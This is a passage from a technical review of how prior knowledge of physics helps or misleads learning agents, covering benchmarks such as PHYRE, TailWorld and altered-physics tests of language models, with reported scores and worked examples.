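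Two changes to AXIOM itself help to separate the causes. Removing merging cut its reward from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. An agent that never merges stores a separate penalty at each spot where it lost points, while a merged component can cover the whole area. The second change gave AXIOM the distance within which objects affect each other, which it normally has to learn. This raised its reward from −49 to −22 on Drive and from 180 to 234 on Explode. Because the rest of the agent stayed the same, this is cleaner evidence for the value of a prior than any of the comparisons with other systems, although the developers had to tune the distance for each game.

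### A prior learned from physics videos

Du and Narasimhan (2019), in *Task-Agnostic Dynamics Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a network learn its prior before it saw any game:

1. They simulated 5,000 videos of shapes bouncing around a room and used 4,500 to train a network to predict the next frame.
2. In a new game, the network predicts the next three frames. The agent chooses its action from these and the current frame.
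3. The network keeps training on the game's own frames while the agent learns to play.

The predictor doesn't use the agent's actions as input, so it can learn from videos in which nobody acts. The baseline, PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning method that receives recent frames but no predictions. It trained on 500,000 extra frames of play to make up for the predictor's pretraining videos. As a control, another predictor was trained on videos of blinking objects, which show what objects look like but not how they move.

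| Average score after 10 million frames | Reach goals | Gather objects | Shoot moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.9 | 44.2 | 23.2 |
| Predictor trained on blinking objects | 24.6 | 48.5 | 31.0 |
| Predictor trained on physics videos | 30.8 | 50.6 | 42.3 |

The gathering scores vary by 5 to 12 points between runs, which is too much to tell which agent did better. In the shooting game, an agent whose predictor had no pretraining scored 35.4. So about 12 points of the 19-point gain over PPO came from having a predictor, and about 7 came from pretraining it.

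Transferring a predictor from one game to another worked better still. A predictor already trained on the gathering game raised the shooting score to 53.7, though it had also seen that game's extra frames. Transferring the agent's policy along with the predictor lowered the score to 40.4. Freezing the predictor after the transfer gave only 30.3, less than training one from scratch, so the learned physics helped only as a starting point for further training.

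The agent beat PPO on eight of the ten Atari games in the main comparison, even though their graphics look nothing like the training videos, but several of those leads are smaller than the variation between runs. It lost at Pong, where agents learned to score by leaving the paddle in one spot instead of tracking the ball, so forecasting was no help.

### Does better prediction mean better control?

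Du and Narasimhan also built a three-dimensional shooting game in which objects partly or fully hide one another. PPO scored 0.86, the agent with the predictor scored 1.73, and an agent given the true future frames scored 4.16, so better forecasts would have raised the score.

For robots the question is harder to answer. A robot can map what it sees directly to a movement, or it can predict the results of several movements and choose among them. The value of prediction is then

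advantage = success rate with predictions − success rate of a matched direct policy

measured on the same tasks. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, went through 160 benchmarks and found that 113 score success in acting and 43 score predictions that nobody acts on. Only four turn predictions into actions, and none of those compares the two kinds of policy ability by ability. Just 11 of the 160 explicitly compare them at all. Jena and colleagues conclude that the field can't yet say whether world models make better robots. They would expect the largest gains where objects are out of sight or the task is long.

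A robot can use a model's predictions to choose its actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that, after training on internet video, the network needed only 62 hours of unlabelled robot footage to learn to take actions as input. It then planned how to grasp and move objects in new surroundings by searching for actions whose predicted outcome came close to a given subgoal. *World Models* notes that the network did this on real robot arms, with no training or reward for the particular task.

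The same family of networks scores at about chance on IntPhys 2, a test based on watching videos. This poor score need not rule out useful control, because grasping a cup in plain view doesn't require object permanence when someone supplies the subgoals.

However, how realistic a generated video looks is a poor guide to how useful it is. In *Dream.exe* (2026), four people rated generated videos of robots at work, and their ratings of physical plausibility had a correlation of −0.03 with whether a robot could carry out the task. LTX 2.3 generated the most plausible videos but had the lowest success rate. *Motubrain* (2026) cites a WorldArena result in which the benchmark's overall video score had a correlation of 0.36 with planning success, so the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in planning success.

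Measures of where things are predict control performance much better. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compared visual networks by how accurately a scene's true state can be recovered from them, and this accuracy correlated with robots' success far more closely than earlier measures did. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026), the error in a robot's estimated position on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how far the robot strayed from its path when it acted on the estimates. But in 5 of 24 conditions, the estimator with the smallest error on recordings did not give the best control. New sensor readings keep correcting a robot, so a model whose long forecasts drift badly may still control it well.

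Average error also doesn't measure whether a forecast depends on the action. Suppose three pushes would move a block 2, 5 and 9 centimetres, and the robot wants to move it as far as possible. A predictor that always predicts 5 is off by 2.3 centimetres on average but gives the robot no reason to prefer any push. One that predicts 6, 9 and 13 is off by 4 centimetres but leads the robot to choose the right push. *World-in-World* (2025) shows real cases where the forecast doesn't follow the action: the command is only to go forward, but the predicted view drifts elsewhere, which can mislead the planner. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends changing the candidate action and checking that the predicted outcome changes with it.

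## Does the knowledge carry over to situations the agent has not met?

Most of the game-playing agents described so far were tested on the same game they had learned. Their scores show how quickly they learned, but are weak evidence of whether the learning is useful in other situations. A situation can be new in several ways. Suppose an agent has learned to drop a red ball so that it knocks a green ball off a ledge and the green ball rolls against a blue wall.

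| Change | Example | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance | The balls have stripes and the background is dark | Everything, if it still recognises the balls |
| New layout | The ledge is higher and the wall is farther away | The plan, with different numbers |
| New combination of known parts | A jar, familiar from other puzzles, stands between the ledge and the wall | What it knows about each part, though not how the parts interact |
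| New kind of task | The agent has to fling the green ball with a catapult | General knowledge of falling and collisions, or of how to search for a solution |

An agent can cope with one of these changes but fail at another. The model that learned from people's judgements of small towers could also judge taller towers, but it failed on pyramids with a block removed. If the laws of motion themselves change, the agent's expectations may be wrong.

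A lower score in the new situation does not prove that nothing carried over. The fair measure compares two learners on the same new task:

transfer = score after the earlier training − score of the same learner without it

### Slightly altered games

Agents can struggle with changes of appearance and detail, which ought to be easy to handle. *HackAtari* (2024) provides altered versions of Atari games for testing how robust agents are. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained agents did much worse on simplified versions of games they had mastered, whereas people do not. The agents had learned shortcuts. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle and ignoring the ball, but this strategy fails when the opponent moves differently.

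Giving an agent objects instead of pixels solves only part of this problem. If the list of objects is correct, a new colour scheme makes no difference. PLATO, which worked from object masks, kept its expectations when tested on rabbits and bowling pins it had not seen before. But the opponent's paddle is an object too, so an agent given an object list can still learn the same shortcut. To avoid it, the agent would also need to expect that the ball's path depends on what the ball hits, not on where the opponent is.

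### PHYRE: familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that tests agents separately on new layouts of familiar puzzles and on new kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle is a flat scene of balls, bars and jars with a goal, such as making the green ball touch the blue wall for three seconds. The agent chooses the position and size of one red ball, then cannot act again until the simulation ends. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the agent tries again, up to 100 times.

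The puzzles come from 25 templates, each with 100 variations. In the familiar test, the agent trains on some variations of a template and plays others. In the unfamiliar test, it plays only templates it never saw in training. Bakhtin and colleagues draw a comparison with animals, citing research in which great apes learned to solve two equivalent trap puzzles but did not seem to apply what they learned from one to the other.

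The score, AUCCESS, rewards early solutions. If *s*ₖ is the share of puzzles the agent has solved within *k* attempts, then

weight of attempt *k*: *w*ₖ = log(*k* + 1) − log(*k*)

AUCCESS = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, for *k* from 1 to 100

The weights add up to log 101 because the terms in between cancel, so a puzzle solved on attempt *j* scores 1 − log *j* / log 101. Solving it on the first attempt scores 100%, on the second 85%, on the third 76%, on the tenth 50% and on the hundredth 0.2%. An agent that solves one puzzle on the first attempt, another on the third and another on the tenth, and never solves a fourth, scores (100 + 76.2 + 50.1 + 0) / 4 = 56.6%.

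The main agent in the study was DQN, a network that takes the opening picture and a proposed ball placement and estimates whether the attempt will succeed, without predicting how anything will move. It learned from 100,000 random attempts at each training puzzle. In the test, it rated 10,000 possible placements and tried the highest-rated ones first.

| AUCCESS (%) | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
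|---|---|---|
| Random placements | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| DQN that keeps learning during the test | – | 56.2 |

DQN lost about 40 points when the templates changed, but it still scored nearly three times as much as random play, so some of its training carried over. The score on unfamiliar templates also depends heavily on which templates the researchers hold out, and it varied by about ten points across their ten ways of dividing the puzzles.

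The 56.2% is harder to interpret because this version of DQN kept training during the test. After each puzzle, it learned from the results of up to 100 attempts, even though the score gives most of its weight to the first few. By the end of the test, the unfamiliar templates were no longer so new to it. The gain is a sign of fast learning, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent knew before the test.

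### Is it better to predict the motion or to guess the outcome?

Bakhtin and colleagues suggested adding a learned model that predicts the motion, since gravity and collisions work in the same way in every template. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, tested whether that helps. They compared two routes from a scene to a verdict:

- guessing: verdict = f(opening picture, with the red ball in place)
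- predicting: verdict = f(predicted motion), where a second network predicts the motion from the opening picture

They used ViT, a standard image classifier, for guessing and RPIN, the best prediction system at the time, for predicting. RPIN receives the outline of every object and forecasts its path ten steps ahead. They also ran a video classifier, TimeSformer, on the opening picture alone, on frames from a learned predictor, and on true frames from the simulator, one second apart.

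| AUCCESS (%) | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| RPIN, predicted paths of objects | 85.5 | 50.9 |
| ViT, opening picture | 84.2 | 56.3 |
| TimeSformer, opening picture | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| TimeSformer, opening picture and three predicted frames | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| TimeSformer, four true frames | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| TimeSformer, eight true frames | About 95 | About 95 |

The image classifier, which was given no information about objects, matched the object-based predictor on familiar templates and beat it by about five points on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned general spatial knowledge, for example that the red ball should go near something that can move.

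The true frames show how much a good forecast would help. With four of them, the classifier scored 28 points higher on unfamiliar templates than with the opening picture alone. This gain is a better guide than the 95% result, because eight seconds into the simulation the green ball may already be resting against its target, in which case the classifier only has to detect the contact.

Learned forecasts gave almost none of this gain. When Li and colleagues trained the predictor on its own first, its frames were much more accurate than when they trained it together with the classifier, but the classifier's verdicts were worse (64.9% and 44.3%). The predictor's error was also seven times larger on unfamiliar templates than on familiar ones. A dynamics model helps with new puzzles only if its predictions stay accurate on them, and this one's didn't. The study covers a single benchmark, and the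 researchers could not determine how accurate a forecast must be to help.

The same four researchers later built I-PHYRE (2024), in which the agent removes blocks at chosen moments so that every red ball falls into a pit. It separates the kinds of change between puzzles more finely than PHYRE does. Agents train on a basic set of puzzles and then face three other sets, one with distracting blocks, one that combines elements of the basic puzzles, and one with more balls.

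### Do video models learn laws or cases?

Why a predictor fails in new scenes is easier to see when the scenes are very simple. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc. The generator sees three frames and continues the video. A program then measures each ball's velocity in the generated frames and averages the difference from the true velocity:

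error = average of | true velocity − generated velocity |

For constant motion, the largest model in this comparison, trained on three million videos, had an error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the training range. This is close to the 0.010 obtained by measuring the true videos in the same way. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range: for a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

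A ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity times the time step, at any speed. A model that stored each ball's position and velocity and applied a linear rule, as AXIOM does, would also work for a faster ball.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the video generators copy the most similar example from training. In one experiment, the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions. Given a slow ball, the model might reverse its direction after the opening frames, because the closest match was a fast ball moving the other way. In another, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares, and the model turned a red square into a ball. When features conflicted, the model matched colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last. Infants seem to have different priorities, if they rely first on a few principles about paths and solidity. However, Kang and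 colleagues' finding comes from generators with at most 456 million parameters, trained only on coloured shapes.

The model did better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues tested this in the PHYRE simulator, using scenes that each contained a red ball and four of eight object types. They held out ten of the 70 possible combinations for the test. People labelled 67% of the model's test videos as physically implausible when it had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

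The larger training set was ten times as big and ten times as varied, so either could have caused the improvement. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separates the effects of size and variety for still images of coloured shapes. With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations of colour and shape raised accuracy on unseen combinations, while more images of each combination did not. When trained on three quarters of the combinations, the model got both colour and shape right on every unseen one. In Kapl and colleagues' comparison of slots and patches, variety mattered in much the same way, even when the network received a perfect list of objects.

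This suggests that a designer who can't supply a prior may be able to get some of its benefit from variety. The prior itself also has limits. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers have often tried to make networks handle new combinations by having them store properties such as colour and shape separately, but that there is little evidence this is enough.

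A more recent result looks better for video models. *ViDecide* (2026) describes generators that solve puzzles by making a video of the solution. They trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with up to three boxes, and on FlowFree, a game of joining coloured dots, on boards of up to 8 × 8 cells. The test puzzles were larger, with four or five boxes in Sokoban and 9 × 9 boards in FlowFree. Generators that produce all the frames together solved almost none of these, while those that produce one frame after another solved 32–51%, or 38–74% after an extra round of training. On new layouts of a block-stacking task, a generator that produces the video in chunks solved 36%, against 14% for one that produces it all at once.

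The two results are compatible. A pushed box in Sokoban moves one cell on a board of any size, so a larger board requires the model to predict more steps but no new quantities. Kang and colleagues tested a model on a speed it had not seen in training. Predicting how real objects move requires handling both longer sequences and new quantities, such as the speed of a ball thrown harder than usual.

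### Skills from other puzzles

An agent facing a new kind of task has little to copy. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with language models. Its benchmark, Interphyre, takes puzzle designs from PHYRE and adds tools for experimenting. Before committing to a placement, the agent can look up exact positions, run part of the simulation, or ask which objects touched.

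Their system, HExA, does not change the model's weights. It builds up written notes:

1. The model plays a few layouts of a puzzle, with up to 25 turns for each.
2. A second model call compares the successes with the failures and writes down short rules ("skills") and common mistakes, each with a note on when it applies.
3. The best of these go into the model's instructions for the next layouts, and the cycle repeats.
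4. The notes are then fixed, and the model plays new layouts.

One of the hardest puzzles uses a catapult. The agent has to drop the red ball on one end of an arm so that the other end flings a green ball into a basket. General knowledge of levers is of little help. On one layout, where the target was at 3.50, a drop from a height of −0.5 sent the green ball too far, to 4.78. A drop from 0.0 sent it behind the catapult, to −0.92, and one from −0.25 landed it close enough, at 3.29.

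| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on new catapult layouts | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One placement, no experiments | 0 |
| Experiments, no notes | 11 |
| Experiments, notes from three other puzzles | 44 |
| Experiments, notes from other catapult layouts | 82.7 |

The third row is the test of transfer. A model call received the notes from the three other puzzles and a written description of the catapult, but no record of anyone playing it, and rewrote the notes to fit. The 44% is 22 of 50 layouts, a large gain over 11%. Chandra and colleagues call the three source puzzles easier, though one of them, "Pass the Parcel", is only barely so. With no notes and a single placement, no model they tested solved any of its layouts, and with experiments but no notes Sonnet solved 20%.

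The notes contained both physics and advice on how to experiment, in roughly equal parts. Six of the nine rules for the catapult concern the mechanics, such as hitting the arm to the right of its pivot. The other three concern the search, such as switching to a different number once adjusting the first has produced opposite failures. Three of the four warnings are also about the search, including one against escaping an overlap in tiny steps.

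The physics is the more doubtful part, because much of it may not have come from the other puzzles. According to one rule, the red ball's turning effect on the arm grows with the cube of its radius because of its mass. Chandra and colleagues trace this rule to three earlier notes about choosing a radius that hits the target or avoids an overlap. There is nothing in them about mass or levers, so the model probably supplied those ideas from its training text. It may also have got them wrong, since the mass of a uniform disc in a flat world grows with the square of its radius. Comparing the notes with ones written from the description of the catapult alone would show how much the other puzzles added.

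Search methods can clearly carry over on their own between games that involve no physics. With the model gpt-oss-120b, notes from the word game Wordle raised success on Mastermind, a code-guessing game, from 68.3% to 93.3%. Notes from Mastermind itself raised it slightly less, to 88.3%.

Rewriting notes for a new puzzle matters as much as what the notes contain. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 12% of layouts of a puzzle called "Two Body Problem" with no notes and 50% with notes from that puzzle. With skills copied unchanged from the easier "Down to Earth", it solved 9.3%, slightly fewer than with no notes. When the system rewrote the "Down to Earth" notes for the new puzzle, it solved 34%. Specific advice, such as where to put the ball, can hurt when the scene changes, so the system has to extract the part that still applies.

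Even good notes did not replace experiments. Sonnet, with its own catapult notes but no simulator, solved 16% of new layouts with a single answer and 42% after 25 turns of reasoning. When it could make up to 25 placements and learned only whether each had succeeded, it solved 90%. GPT-6 Astra, which does well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, solved 6% of catapult layouts with one placement and 100% with notes and experiments.

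### From two games to four others

In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) instead stored the experience in a model's weights. They trained the 7-billion-parameter vision language model Qwen2.5-VL on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then had it play the other four games in their DeepPHY benchmark with no further training. The model's input includes a record of its failed attempts. In the full system, the model proposes 32 actions, and a second model trained to predict whether an action will succeed helps choose among them.

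| Tasks solved (%) | Random play | Model before training | After training | After training, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooltool | 48.0 | 26.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Angry Birds | 17.7 | 20.6 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 17.1 | 21.2 |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 19.0 |

The Pooltool figures don't fit Xu and colleagues' reading of these results as evidence that the model acquires physical intuition that carries over. The figures count success within 15 attempts at a pool shot, and random play reached 48%. On the first attempt, the fully trained system succeeded 0% of the time and the untrained model 23.5%, though the untrained model gained only three more percentage points from the other 14 attempts. Training seems to have taught the model to keep trying different shots, which helps a lot when there are few to choose from, without improving its prediction of the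 first shot.

Angry Birds gives better evidence that knowledge of physics carries over. The player has one shot for each bird, which leaves less room for trial and error. The trained system cleared 16 of the 34 levels, compared with six for random play. Most of the benefit came from training on PHYRE. A model trained on PHYRE alone solved 41% of the levels, and one trained on I-PHYRE alone solved 24%. In PHYRE, the player chooses where to put a ball so that it hits things in the right order, much like aiming a slingshot. On Kinetix, where the player controls motors and thrusters, the trained model did no better than random play.

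Training on one of the two games also did not improve the model's performance on the other. After training on I-PHYRE alone, the model solved 8% of PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 10% before training. After training on PHYRE alone, it solved 29% of I-PHYRE puzzles, compared with 32% before. Both games have the same gravity and solid blocks, but they differ in what the player does, which was enough to prevent transfer.

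The predictor's contribution was small in all four new games, between −0.2 and about 4 points. It had been trained on the same two games as the model that received its forecasts, so those forecasts may have had the weakness that Li and colleagues found in theirs.

Xu and colleagues also tested how well a model solves puzzles immediately and how well it finds solutions by trial and error. They trained two copies of the model on the same number of PHYRE examples. One copy saw only solutions that worked the first time, and the other saw whole sequences of failed attempts that ended in a solution. The copy trained only on solutions solved more new puzzles on its first attempt, 13.2% against 3.7%. By the tenth attempt, the copy trained on whole sequences had solved more, 36.1% against 29.1%.

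## When do prior expectations mislead a learner?

An agent in a new situation brings its old expectations along, and some of them may be wrong there. Suppose a ball bounces according to one of two rules, and experience has led the learner to favour the common rule by 16 to 1. Suppose also that each bounce is twice as likely under the true rule as under the other, so that by Bayes' rule each bounce doubles the odds of the true rule. With these invented numbers, the learner needs this many bounces to be 94% sure of the truth:

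| | With the 16-to-1 prior | With no preference |
|---|---|---|
| The common rule is true | 0 | 4 |
| The rare rule is true | 8 | 4 |

The prior saves the learner four bounces when the common rule holds and adds four when the rare rule holds, so it helps on average as long as the common rule holds more than half the time. If the learner moves somewhere the rare rule holds two times in three, the prior adds about 1.3 bounces on average.

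A learner that gives the true rule a probability of zero can never learn it, because evidence multiplies the prior probability and any multiple of zero is zero. ADEPT avoids this by giving every object a tiny chance of vanishing for no reason. The structured physics models of Wang and colleagues allow friction only to remove energy, so no amount of data would let them represent a world where friction adds it. But the restriction also has a benefit. When the researchers allowed either sign, the model learned a slightly negative friction, which adds energy, for a world that conserves energy.

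### TailWorld: two futures from one starting state

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, built a benchmark called TailWorld to test what a model does when a demonstration contradicts what was common in its training. Each task has three steps:

1. The model watches a short video in which a disc hits a movable pillar, or in the 3D version a sphere hits a cylinder. The bounciness and relative weight of the objects vary between tasks, but their appearance does not.
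2. It sees the first half-second of a new scene, with the same rule but different positions and speeds. Nothing collides in that half-second, so it reveals nothing about the rule.
3. It predicts the next five seconds, including the collisions.

The simulator computes two futures from the same starting state, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. An ordinary error score doesn't show whether a model is inaccurate or has ignored the demonstration, but a prediction close to the second future suggests that it ignored the demonstration.

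Rare rules always make up 5% of the training examples, while common ones make up 5%, 20% or 80%, so the ratio of common to rare is 1:1, 4:1 or 16:1. Since the number of rare examples stays the same, if a model gets worse on rare rules as the ratio rises, a shortage of rare examples can't be the cause.

| Average position error (metres) | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT (Xiao and colleagues' own method) | 0.090 | 0.099 |
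| MaNGO | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| CoPhyNet | 0.190 | 0.202 |
| NCF | 0.299 | 0.177 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.438 | 0.587 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.469 | 0.686 |

MaNGO, CoPhyNet and NCF, which are methods for adapting to new dynamics, were trained on TailWorld. The large video generators Cosmos and Wan were not, so their errors can't come from TailWorld's mixture of common and rare rules. The evidence for a pull toward the common rule is mainly a set of example trajectories in which MaNGO's predictions after a rare collision were closer to what the common rule would produce than to what actually happened. This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since the title refers to world models in general.

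In another test, Xiao and colleagues kept the new scene fixed and changed only the demonstration. RIFT's prediction shifted in the right direction in every valid 2D case, and no competing method matched it on both the direction of the shift and the resulting gain in accuracy.

### How RIFT weighs evidence against frequency

RIFT (Rule Inference for Transfer) predicts motion with

next position = 2 × present position − previous position + b + A*z*

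The first two terms continue the motion at constant speed, so a ball that was at 1.0 metres and is now at 1.2 goes to 1.4. The term b is a correction that applies under every rule. The rule is a short list of numbers, *z*, which A converts into an effect on the objects in their current state. RIFT infers *z* from the demonstration and keeps it fixed in the new scene.

RIFT also has a library of rules fitted to its training environments. It adjusts each one to fit the demonstration and computes a cost, E, which adds up the remaining misfit and a penalty for moving away from the library entry. It then picks the rule with the lowest value of

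E − τ log *n*

where *n* is how often the rule's environment appeared in training and τ (tau) sets how much that frequency counts. A rare rule therefore beats a common one when

E(common) − E(rare) > τ log(*n*_common / *n*_rare)

For a ratio of 16, the logarithm is 2.77. With τ = 1 the rare rule needs an advantage of more than 2.77, and with τ = 0.25 it needs only 0.69. In effect, the first setting treats the common rule as 16 times as likely beforehand, and the second as twice as likely, since 16 to the power 0.25 is 2. Here are three demonstrations with invented costs:

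| Demonstration | True rule | E(common) | E(rare) | Rare rule's advantage | Choice at τ = 1 | Choice at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and clear | Rare | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Rare | Rare |
| Brief | Rare | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Common (wrong) | Rare |
| Noisy | Common | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Common | Rare (wrong) |

A smaller τ lets RIFT recognise a rare rule from less evidence, but it also makes RIFT more likely to mistake noise for a rare rule. With a long, clear demonstration τ hardly matters, and Xiao and colleagues did find RIFT less sensitive to it when RIFT saw the full six-second video. With no demonstration, every library entry has a cost of zero, so RIFT chooses by frequency alone, and at τ = 0 it has no basis for choosing. RIFT had higher errors than its rivals without a demonstration, but a video ending 0.6 seconds after the first collision was enough to make its errors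 lower than theirs.

The best value of τ depends on where the system will be used. If E measures improbability accurately and new scenes come in the same proportions as the training scenes, τ = 1 gives the fewest wrong choices. If all rules are equally common in the new scenes, τ = 0 does. A designer can change τ without retraining, whereas an ordinary network's preference for common rules is spread through its weights. However, every rule in the collision tests had appeared in training, so those tests don't show how RIFT performs on an entirely new rule. RIFT also had the lowest error on two sets of real videos, but these showed only pendulums.

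### Predicting the average

A model that can't identify the rule may also predict something between the possible outcomes. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opaque bottle, which looks the same full or empty but moves differently when pushed. Suppose a push moves an empty bottle 10 centimetres and a full one 2, and 80% of the bottles in training were empty. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 centimetres, which is wrong for both full and empty bottles.

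One remedy is to let the robot first push objects around in the scene. A network compresses the recording into a single code, and the model uses that code for every later prediction in the scene, with its weights unchanged. This improved both prediction and planning in four simulated environments. The robot has to make contact with the objects, because a clip in which nothing moves gives the network no information about how they behave. The code also becomes out of date if an object changes, for example when someone fills a bottle.

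A model can be given the right information and still not use it. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) reports that video generators tend to show an object in its most common kind of interaction even when the prompt describes a different outcome.

### Language models in worlds with other laws

Language models know a lot of textbook physics, so they are a good test of whether a learner can set its prior aside. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro plain-language observations from three worlds. In the first, force sets speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a pushed block moves at a steady speed and stops the instant the push ends. In the second, which follows Aristotle, heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature. In the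 third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, including a pendulum's swing, the temperature of sealed tea and the speed of a spinning top.

Each model had to work out rules from 10 to 12 observations, restate them precisely, predict new cases, and review its own work for errors. Every step ran in a fresh session that received only the written results of earlier steps. Each model made five attempts per world.

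| World | Attempts with correct rules at the first step | Attempts that passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the first two worlds, most failures at the first step came from Gemini, which reverted to Newtonian physics in four of five attempts in each. In Decay World, the models often described each object's decline correctly but did not identify the single rate that applied to all of them.

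In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model assumed that energy was what decayed. For example, a flywheel in this world loses 1% of its speed each second, so one spinning at 200 radians per second slows to 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73 after 100 seconds. If it lost 1% of its energy each second instead, its speed would fall by only about 0.5% a second, because energy grows with the square of speed, and the answer would be about 121. The observations don't mention energy. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions reverted to standard physics in this way, so prior knowledge of physics doesn't always cause this kind of error.

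Passing depended partly on wording and organisation. Using a banned word such as "mass" or "acceleration", even to deny that it applied, counted as a failure, and GPT-5.5 failed three attempts in the first world only because its rules were badly organised. With five attempts per model, the study is also too small to rank the models. The most worrying result is that in the final review, the models reported no error in 22 of the 30 attempts that had an error in the first three steps.

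### Newer models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested 12 newer models in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They placed each model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told it only to explore freely and report what it learned. One of the 15 scenes had ordinary physics, and the others each had one altered law. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 named the right law equally often, but without adequate evidence.

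In one scene, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten time units. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start to move by itself, dropped its planned experiment and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but kept to its original plan.

Astra's failures differ from those in Zhang's test. The evidence supported its claims in 97.6% of attempts, but it usually reported only part of the law. For example, it would report that two red balls attract each other but not how the pull depends on distance. Telling it that the laws might be altered and giving it a clue raised its success rate to 28.6%. Allowing it more turns did not help, because it stopped after about 40 either way.

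Models do better when they know from the start that something is odd. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, warned models that the laws of physics might differ and let them run experiments in 22 simulated worlds. The strongest passed about half, and failed consistently where the cause was hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle. The three tests differ too much for their scores to show a trend, and none includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

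### What would make a prior safe to use?

A prior is safe to use if evidence can overrule it and the agent can tell when the prior has failed. The first condition rules out probabilities of zero and calls for something like RIFT's τ, which keeps the preference for common rules within known limits. The second is harder to meet, since Zhang's result suggests that an agent is poor at finding a mistaken assumption by rereading its own reasoning. It does better to record its prediction before acting and compare it with the outcome.

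Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe a language-model agent built around this comparison. The model's weights, and so its prior, never change, but the agent keeps a separate list of rules about its surroundings:

1. Before acting, the agent predicts the result. If the result differs, it writes down one or more possible rules in the form "if C holds and I do A, then Y happens".
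2. It tests them, either in the course of its work or with an experiment. It runs an experiment only if the answer could change what it does next.
3. A rule may guide decisions only after support from separate occasions, objects and tests. The event that suggested the rule never counts as sufficient support.
4. A counterexample narrows the rule. If too little support remains, the rule loses its influence, and after repeated counterexamples with no support left, the agent drops it.

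The robot agents that kept loading a carton after it had buckled lacked a procedure like this. The procedure's strict third step also has a drawback, because an agent may have to crush several cartons before it is allowed to act on what it has learned.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 44.8% for a matched version that could not use learned rules. Household tasks mostly fit what a language model already expects, so being able to correct a prior can help even where the prior is mostly right. The agent also recovered when the rules of a grid game changed without warning.

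### Most situations are ordinary

A weak prior can also mislead a learner. Cups fall and walls block balls in nearly every room a robot will enter, and an agent that doubts this will waste time and see exceptions that aren't there. Of the reports Yang and colleagues collected in the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. One model decided that a grey floor tile was slippery because a ball rolled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving before the push. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had no reports rejected in that scene, so a model can notice strange events without seeing them everywhere.

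A learner with a strong prior is also often right to resist evidence. If a camera shows a cup passing through a table, a faulty camera is by far the more likely explanation. Worlds where heat and motion dissipate at the same rate are useful for testing whether a model reasons about physics or repeats what it has memorised, but failing in them is weak evidence that it would fail in a kitchen. Even turning gravity sideways in a game delayed human players only a little.

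What varies in a kitchen is whether the bottle is full, the floor wet or the lid transparent. This suggests giving an agent strong priors about general principles, such as solidity and permanence, and weak ones about hidden properties, such as weight and friction. For the second group, how often the prior fails matters less than what a failure costs. Checking first is worthwhile when

chance that the prior is wrong × cost of acting on it > cost of checking

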